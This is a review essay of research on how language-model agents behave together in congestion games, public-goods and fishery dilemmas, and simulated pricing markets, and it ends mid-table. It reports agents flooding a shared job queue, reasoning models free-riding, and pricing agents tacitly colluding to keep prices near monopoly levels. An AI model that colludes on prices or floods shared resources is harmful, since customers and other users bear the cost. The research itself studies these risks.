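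The comparison between levels also has a serious weakness. Level 1 is a calculated baseline in which each agent goes with probability C/N, so average demand always equals capacity. By contrast, the more sophisticated agents started with dispositions evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so if their models make the same forecast, an average of 3.5 agents go, regardless of the forecast or capacity. Dispositions could change later, but Johnson reports that at level 5 demand stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

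Seven agents that flip fair coins are therefore a useful baseline for level 1. The table gives the percentage of rounds with an overload.

| Capacity | Coins weighted to C/N (level 1) | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins reproduce the crossover near C/N = 0.5, and their 94% at C = 1 is close to Johnson's 91.5%, so the crossover may have little to do with intelligence. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware on the cars. But that firmware would need both numbers as inputs, and level 1 does well under scarcity because this information is built into it.

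Johnson added the grouping mechanism as a separate layer of code and acknowledges that agents might not form such groups by themselves. The models had at most 410 million parameters and only continued lists of numbers. Johnson argues that models this small are realistic for devices without a reliable internet connection. Still, such models are a poor guide to agents that can read the rules of a game and think about what the others will do.

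### Do larger models do worse?

Johnson cites the companion study by Mori and Johnson as evidence that larger models coordinate worse. Mori and Johnson put commercial models in groups of three or four, told each model the group size and the capacity, and instructed it to maximise its own score. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent had instead used the resource at random with a probability of one half, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

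Random choice is the wrong baseline for selfish agents, however. Under the scoring rule, staying away wins only if all three others go, while going wins if at most one other does. If all four agents go with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is therefore about 65%, which overloads 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this, so ordinary self-interest could account for their result, but the larger models' additional overloads need another explanation.

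The explanation may be the prompts. Mori and Johnson gave many agents a personality, and when three large models competed for one place, overloads ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. This gap is more than three times the gap between large and small models. The runs also differed in how the experimenters added randomness. The size comparison has no error bars, and Mori and Johnson say it may be confounded. They also report that 19 of 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models were of a type that got the resource fairly regularly, which is hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5%.

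A more careful comparison gives the idea some support. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had eleven agents repeatedly choose between two sides. In each round, agents on the less crowded side gained a point and the rest lost one. All the agents received the same neutral prompt. Groups running on Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40 points per agent per round, while groups running on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26. Choosing by coin flip would lose about 0.25, so the weaker model did about as well as chance and the stronger one did worse.

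In mixed groups, a single Pro agent did better than the ten Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 points a round, but six Pro agents did worse than the five Flash-Lite agents by 0.33. Six agents that follow the same rule are the majority whichever side they choose, so they lose together. Chong and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to sharing a model rather than to the model's strength, and suggest testing this with a group of mid-level models. They ran each setting only one to three times.

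More capable models may also behave more alike, though. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to mispricing. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between pairs of more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. Mixing models from several companies may therefore do less to prevent crowding than one might hope. In a simulated market, similar behaviour helped when the traders had accurate information, because they all pushed the price towards its true value. But when they all read the same false commentary, pricing errors in a market made up entirely of AI traders were five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

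In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one-round games without communicating. In two-player games that reward choosing different actions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the equilibrium benchmark, while several small open models scored near the worst possible result. Size did not predict performance among the open models. The researchers left the two frontier models out of the congestion games with larger teams because of the cost, so the models' success in pairs may not extend to larger groups.

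Together, these studies suggest that a more capable model can be more consistent than a weaker one, which is a disadvantage when success depends on agents acting differently from one another. They don't show that more capable agents are generally worse at sharing capacity.

### Capacity that nobody used

Crowding can also leave working capacity idle. In the main experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, each of sixteen agents had four rounds to finish its own job. The larger server was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report lagged by two rounds and still listed it as unavailable.

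The agents first had to discover that the larger server had recovered. In one test, twelve agents that had seen no successful request at that server were free to choose a server once it was working again. With the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, none tried it in 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word note explaining that the server could recover and a sufficiently detailed status report, GPT-6 Luna agents tried it 58% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents 99% of the time. The Luna agents completed more jobs (7.5 of a possible 8, compared with 6.1 for Haiku) because some of them stayed with the smaller server.

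In another test, nine agents had one round left and saw a record showing that the larger server was working. The larger server could take six jobs, and the smaller one could take two.

| How the nine agents choose | Expected jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Someone assigns each agent to a server | 8 |
| Each chooses the larger server with the best common probability (74%) | 7.40 |
| Each chooses it with the self-interested equilibrium probability (81%) | 7.29 |
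| All choose the larger server | 6 |

Two GPT models and two Claude models nearly always sent every job to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. Selfishness can explain very little of the shortfall, since perfectly selfish agents would lose only 0.11 jobs compared with the best independent choice. Choosing the larger server was not in an agent's own interest, because when the other eight choose it, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at the smaller one.

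Telling the agents that nine of them remained did not stop them from crowding onto the larger server. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose it every time, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still crowded onto it even though they reasoned before answering.

Giving the agents something different to reason about helped. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

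| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The two conditions with numbers used the same prompts and differed only in how the experimenters distributed them among groups. Sol and Gemini chose each server at about the same rate in both conditions. With a common number, whole groups of Sol agents chose the same server, sometimes the smaller one.

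Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers until it had a rule for using them. The rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. For Luna, this rule worked no better than one that directed only the agents with low numbers.

Crowding also did no harm when the agents had slack. If only six jobs remained, or if there was another round left, sending everything to the larger server still completed as many jobs as possible. Identical agents pose less risk to a delivery firm with a whole night to charge its vans than to one with an hour.

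### Selfishness or similarity

One way to tell the two causes apart is to check whether an agent would gain by changing only its own behavior. In the commons model it would not, because selfish users are already at an equilibrium. If an agent could easily do better this way, selfishness does not explain its behavior.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average travel time was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were likely to switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

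With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched to the emptier road would cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. Hardly any switched, even after 100 rounds. Claude and Gemini models also became more reluctant to take the emptier road, but they did not get stuck on one road in the same way, and neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on.

Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed split almost evenly between the roads. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In this case, the agents' mistake mainly hurt whoever they were driving for.

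Agents with a shared goal can fail in the same way. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), four agents each decided whether to take part in an activity. All four aimed to bring the share taking part as close as possible to one third. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range.

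This worked well when each agent had its own identifier. When all four shared one, about 90% of groups were unanimous, and the group's loss (the squared distance from the target) was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would give. No agent could gain at another's expense, so selfishness can't have been the cause. Explicitly telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced the problem but did not remove it.

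Agents also make similar choices in simpler tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded both if their answers differed. Copies of the same language model gave matching answers 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Training agents to care about each other's rewards would not obviously help, because they already share a goal.

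The job-queue experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is harder to classify. Agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. The post gives few details of the design, so it isn't clear how many jobs the system could have handled if the agents had sent fewer requests.

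Anthropic presents the run as a failure caused by conformity, alongside a project in which 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. The agents' similarity probably explains why they all started polling rapidly at once. But an agent that polls more often may well get more of its own jobs through, at least until the queue is overloaded, and one that slows down alone may lose its place. Quite different agents could therefore end up competing in the same way if each cared only about its own jobs. Repeating the experiment with agents that share a goal would help to separate the effect of similarity from that of self-interest.

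The remedy depends on why the agents flood the queue. Random numbers can spread agents across two servers, but they give no agent a reason to poll less often. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue, and notes that the forum's success would depend on the agents' motivations. An agreement might be enough for agents that flooded the queue only because they thought alike, but selfish agents would also need a limit enforced by the queue, since each could gain by polling more often than it had promised.

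## Language models in games of cooperation and defection

Agents in the congestion games often did badly because they were too similar to one another, not because they were selfish. Social dilemmas test selfishness more directly. Researchers describe a dilemma in a prompt, ask a language model for its move and count how often it cooperates. Whether stronger models defect more depends on what "stronger" means and on which game they play.

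### A shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model fish the same lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

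If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake always refills and each agent gets 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything again. Even a selfish agent should hold back if it expects the others to, because taking the 60 tons they leave in the first month would give it only half of what it would get from a year of restraint.

Most of the fifteen models destroyed the resource in every run, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Only the stronger models cooperated for long, so these results don't support the idea that stronger models defect more, though all the models tested are now old.

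Poor foresight seems to explain the weaker models' results better than a lack of goodwill does. Piatti and colleagues separately tested whether each model could work out the largest sustainable catch when it had to guess what the others would do. Scores on this test accounted for 82% of the variation in how long the resource lasted. Reminding agents of the largest amount that every agent could take without shrinking the stock made the resource last four months longer on average.

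In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The fish stock then survived in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8. A difference of three runs could be chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half. In one run that went well, the newcomer started with a large catch and the others persuaded it to take less.

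### Reasoning and free-riding

The worry about capability came mainly from studies of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared such models with ordinary ones from the same developers. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a shared project, which doubles the points and divides them equally among the four. A player that contributes gets back only 50 points from its own contribution, so it always earns more by keeping its points, but everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute.

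The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated, first without and then with reasoning.

| Models compared | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

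Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but only slightly in Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning. When it reasoned in fifteen steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. The prompt never told the model to earn as much as possible, but the model could introduce that goal in its reasoning. In one five-step example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

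Groups of four then played ten rounds, and the results followed the usual pattern of a social dilemma. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for fifteen rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Agents could not talk, and their identifiers changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

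Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69% of the time, mostly in the group without sanctions. o1-preview contributed 9.2 tokens and free-rode 51% of the time.

The results for o3-mini complicate this pattern. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. At high effort, it also switched between cooperating and defecting, and it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. Their comparison of ordinary and reasoning models also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in training.

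### Developers, sizes and generations

A much larger comparison suggests that reasoning is not the main cause. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and ten games classed as cooperation. The models played similarly to one another in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates in the cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

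Three pairs of models in Affonso's study differed mainly in whether they reasoned before choosing. With reasoning, cooperation fell from 39.8% to 39.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. These results don't show the collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado found, but most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, so models could benefit from cooperation in later rounds.

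Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. In OpenAI's "Mini" line, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's "Flash" line, it rose from 8% to 29% to 57% over three generations. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore find the new version much more or much less cooperative with its partners.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation, but the supporting table gives only averages and ranges. The ranges overlap heavily, with OpenAI's models running from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%. Grouping the 25 published cooperation rates by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine frontier models, which averaged 55%,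 from the other sixteen, which averaged 30%, accounts for 36%, compared with 4% for a random split. Capability may therefore matter about as much as the developer, and the more capable models in this sample tended to cooperate more.

That comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the frontier models played only scripted opponents, once in each condition, while the others also played one another. Most models cooperate when their opponent does, and opponents cooperated with Claude Opus 4.6 in about 72% of rounds but with Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 50%. It is therefore safer to compare how often models cooperate when the opponent has just cooperated. GPT-4.1 Nano did so 35% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 63%, the full GPT-4.1 72%, Haiku 69% and Opus 93%.

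A model's average cooperation rate can obscure why it cooperates. All players knew the game would last ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. If two delivery firms agreed to share chargers through Friday, an agent like Gemini 3 Pro acting for one of them might stop sharing on Friday. Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

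### Longer memories

An agent needs some memory to reward cooperation and punish cheating, so more memory might help. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models in four repeated games, varying how many past rounds each agent could see from none to 80. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The agents knew this and were instructed to maximise their long-term reward.

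Most models cooperated little when they could see no earlier rounds, but cooperation usually rose sharply once they could see one or two. With longer histories, cooperation stayed at 95% or more in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game and declined in the other 18. Some declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in a game of trust, but others were large.

The study included OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The table gives their cooperation rates in three of the games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money, and each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other.

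| Game | 20B, sees 2 rounds | 20B, sees 80 | 120B, sees 2 rounds | 120B, sees 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 44% | 5% | 75% | 4% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 42% | 3% | 93% | 13% |

The larger model cooperated more in all three games with a short memory, but with a long memory this difference disappeared in the public goods game and mostly disappeared in the traveller's dilemma.

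The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, much of the lost cooperation returned. With real records, one defection stayed visible for 80 rounds, and agents kept finding reasons to retaliate. Writing out their reasoning often reduced cooperation further. In the game where reasoning hurt Llama-3.3-70B most, it lowered the model's cooperation rate from 100% to 7%. But the same model still cooperated fully with reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

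Higher reward does not explain why these agents defected. As the memory of Gemma-3-12B grew from 2 rounds to 80 in the trust game, its cooperation rate fell from 51% to 10% and its own reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Longer memory therefore made this agent less capable, if capability means achieving one's objective.

Liu and colleagues reversed the decline by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also rose in the three games not used in training. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to reason about long-term consequences.

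### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate because of what is at stake. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

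A player that pays 20, an equal share of the target, keeps the other 20 for certain if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group should therefore pay only if p is above 1/2. When p is zero, a contribution costs the player money and benefits nobody.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average total contribution per player.

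| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, told to be selfish | 10% risk, told to be selfish | 90% risk, told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

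The instruction stopped most of the pointless contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and its share at high risk. Strong aversion to risk could explain why Haiku and Gemini still contributed 20 at a 10% risk. Under the original prompt, however, Haiku, Gemini and Luna contributed about the same amount whatever the risk, even though they usually answered correctly when asked separately which strategy earned more at a given risk.

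In Qwen's groups, agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at about 108 units, short of the 120 it needed. They skipped the last contribution about as often when it was needed as when it wasn't, so this looks more like a habit than a calculated attempt to free-ride. It still caused groups to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

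Huynh and colleagues used these results to calculate what would happen if agents copied whichever models earned more. Unless disaster is certain, whoever contributes least in a group expects to end up with the most, because everyone in the group faces the same disaster. In a population of six agents, copying therefore favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk of disaster, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random.

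When groups of six were drawn at random from a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Qwen agents still did better than the others in their own group, but they often caused that group to fail, while Gemini agents in other groups kept their savings. The advantage shifted from Qwen to Gemini once the population reached seven or eight. At low risk, copying favoured Qwen in both populations.

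Competitive selection can therefore favour either free-riders or cooperators, depending on whom agents compare themselves with. A firm that chooses a delivery agent because it beats the rival on the same street makes the same comparison as agents in the six-agent population. If the firm compares agents across many streets, it may notice that the ones that beat their neighbours also leave everyone on their street short of chargers. However, the winner in this calculation could change when copying was only weakly tied to earnings or when one of the five models was left out.

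### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study varied and what happened to cooperation.

| Study | Measure of capability | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Size and general strength of the model | Rose |
| Li and Shirado | Reasoning model against ordinary model | Fell, but only slightly for Claude |
| Li and Shirado | Number of reasoning steps forced on GPT-4o | Fell |
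| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Reasoning models against ordinary models | Fell |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Reasoning effort of o3-mini | Average contribution rose, with unstable play at the top setting |
| Affonso | Reasoning on or off | Little change in two pairs, a small rise in the third |
| Affonso | Size within a model family | Rose |
| Affonso | Model generation | Fell at OpenAI, rose at Google |
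| Liu and colleagues | Length of remembered history | Fell in 18 of 28 cases, stayed high in 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | Size of GPT-OSS | Rose with a short memory, mostly no clear gain with a long one |
| Huynh and colleagues | None (five models from different developers) | Not tested |

Differences between the games may explain part of the disagreement. In a public goods game played once, a selfish player always does best by defecting, and a model that reasons is more likely to notice this. In the fishery, restraint usually benefits even a selfish agent, and stronger models were better at seeing why. On this view, more capable models are more likely to choose whatever the payoffs favour, so extra capability is dangerous where defection has the higher payoff. Similarly, in the grid-world experiments, a larger network made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in another.

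This explanation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues' agents defected even though steady cooperation would have earned them more, and several of Huynh and colleagues' models identified the more profitable option but didn't choose it. Both results suggest that models often follow habits or patterns in the prompt.

### What a cooperative move can tell us

Language models are trained on text about these games. Li and Shirado did not tell their models how many rounds there would be, partly because the models might have learned from the literature that cooperation is the best policy in repeated play. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters but kept the standard payoffs, which a model could easily recognise. When o1 keeps its points or Gemini 3 Pro defects in the last round, it may be repeating the standard answer to a problem it recognises. The same model might not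 treat a queue for chargers as a public goods game.

The prompts matter at least as much. Li and Shirado, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and Affonso did not tell the models what to aim for, so their results show what models do when left to choose a goal, not how an agent behaves once its owner has told it to maximise profit. The greedy newcomer in GovSim and the cash instruction in the collective-risk game come closer to testing this, and in both cases a sentence or two changed the outcome substantially. Affonso planned to vary the framing and the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so the 48-fold range might be quite different under another prompt.

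A high cooperation rate isn't good evidence that a model cares about others. Contributing in a game with no risk helps nobody, and Grok and Qwen kept contributing after the group could no longer reach its target. Models may split the total evenly because that is the obvious answer to a prompt that mentions a target, six players and ten rounds. An agent that cooperates for this reason would probably stop being considerate in a situation with no obvious share to contribute, such as deciding where to park.

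The points also have no value to the language model. Unlike a learner in Gathering that misses out on apples, it loses nothing by giving away 100 points and does not learn from the result, so generosity may be unusually easy. For the same reason, a model that keeps its points has not shown that it would harm someone for a real gain.

These games mostly leave out bystanders, since everyone affected is also a player. The closest they come is a game in which Li and Shirado showed models one participant taking points from another, who could do nothing about it. The model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished the taker slightly more often than its non-reasoning one (100% against 95%). Even this game measures whether a model will punish harm done by someone else, not whether it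 will avoid causing harm itself.

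## Pricing agents in simulated markets

In most social dilemmas we hope the agents will cooperate, but when agents set prices for rival sellers we want them to compete, because the sellers' customers pay for any cooperation through higher prices.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

If two sellers offer the same good and every customer buys from the cheaper one, either seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. In equilibrium, both charge roughly what the good costs them. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Sellers can charge somewhat more if some customers prefer one of them for another reason, such as a convenient delivery slot.

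Several of the experiments use the same simulated market of this second kind. Suppose it has two delivery firms and 100 potential customers, and each delivery costs the firm 1. The competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium if the firms set prices only once, is 1.47. At that price 94 customers buy and each firm earns 22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. At that price 21 fewer customers would buy, but each firm's profit would rise to 34. If one firm cut its price to 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92, it would earn 41 and its rival would earn 20. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 34, S = 20, T = 41 and P = 22.

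Those payoffs leave out the customers. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by 23, but customers lose 39, measured by how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did. Making the agents care about each other would not help customers, because two agents that gave the rival's profit the same weight as their own would settle on a price of 1.92. If they also gave customers equal weight, they would charge 1.

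### Learning to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learners would find the higher price by themselves. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. Two independent Q-learners each choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.
2. Each learner sees both prices from the previous period, and its reward is its own profit. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices.
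3. After each period, it updates the one entry it has just used.
4. It chooses at random to begin with, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimated value.
5. The session ends when neither learner's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% if sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

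High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the learners might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one trained learner to cut its price for a single period and then let it choose freely again. If both had been charging 1.78, the other learner responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. After a small forced cut, both learners went lower still in the next period, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to normal.

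Learners with no memory of previous prices could not punish a rival, and they priced almost competitively. Learners that gave the next period only 0.35 times the weight of the current one had no reason to avoid punishment. Their profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse list of prices. The far-sighted learners' strategies were close to optimal, since the best possible reply to the rival's final strategy would have earned them only about 0.2% more on average.

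These pricing agents learned to cooperate at the customers' expense. They could respond to the rival's last price, whereas the learners in Gathering could not retaliate for a rival's earlier attack.

### Slow learning and the choice of algorithm

The main objection is that this takes too long to matter. In a typical setting, the learners needed 850,000 periods to settle down. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, during which they would often be setting prices at random.

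Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before learning is complete, and that firms could train their agents in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained agents with new partners. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the agents had learned applied only to their old partner. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

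Other critics argue that the result depends on the algorithm's design, a debate Lee (2026) reviews in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Some researchers found that learners can appear to collude merely because they explore too little. Others found that prices may become competitive if a learner also calculates what it would have earned at prices it didn't choose.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) strengthen this objection in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They tested seven standard learning algorithms other than Q-learning in a market where two sellers offer identical goods. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had reached roughly the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners still achieved a profit gain above 77% when the goods were identical, so the type of good probably doesn't explain the difference. Three of the seven algorithms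 learned only from their own profits, so they could not identify a rival's price cut and punish it.

But slow learning doesn't necessarily protect customers. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, pairs of sellers took a median of 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices when neither seller used its rival's price to work out what it would have earned at other prices. Customers could overpay for years while the sellers learned to compete.

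### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion or reveal that its rival was also a language model. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

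The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts, which differed by only a few lines. The first told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive strategies and said that a lower price usually leads to more sales. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the first prompt. The average price with the second was 1.69, and the profit gain was about 55%.

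The second prompt gave the agents no new information, because agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more. A firm could therefore raise its prices through an innocent choice of words. But when agents with different prompts competed, the one with the second prompt earned more, so a firm that wants to beat its rival has a reason to choose that more aggressive wording.

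Wording also mattered in auctions, where bidders can collude by bidding low. When two bidders were reminded that low bids are more profitable, each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% when they were reminded that high bids win more often.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the markets to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.04 on average, while one about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding a price war therefore contribute to high prices, but these effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

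The evidence that language models punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence that Q-learners do. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01. Lee found similarly weak responses in markets with four sellers, each running on a cheap model with little or no reasoning. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would have earned 70% more as long as the other three did not respond. These high prices therefore seem to depend partly on sellers passing up profitable price cuts that a more single-minded agent might make.

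Lee's results varied greatly between models. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
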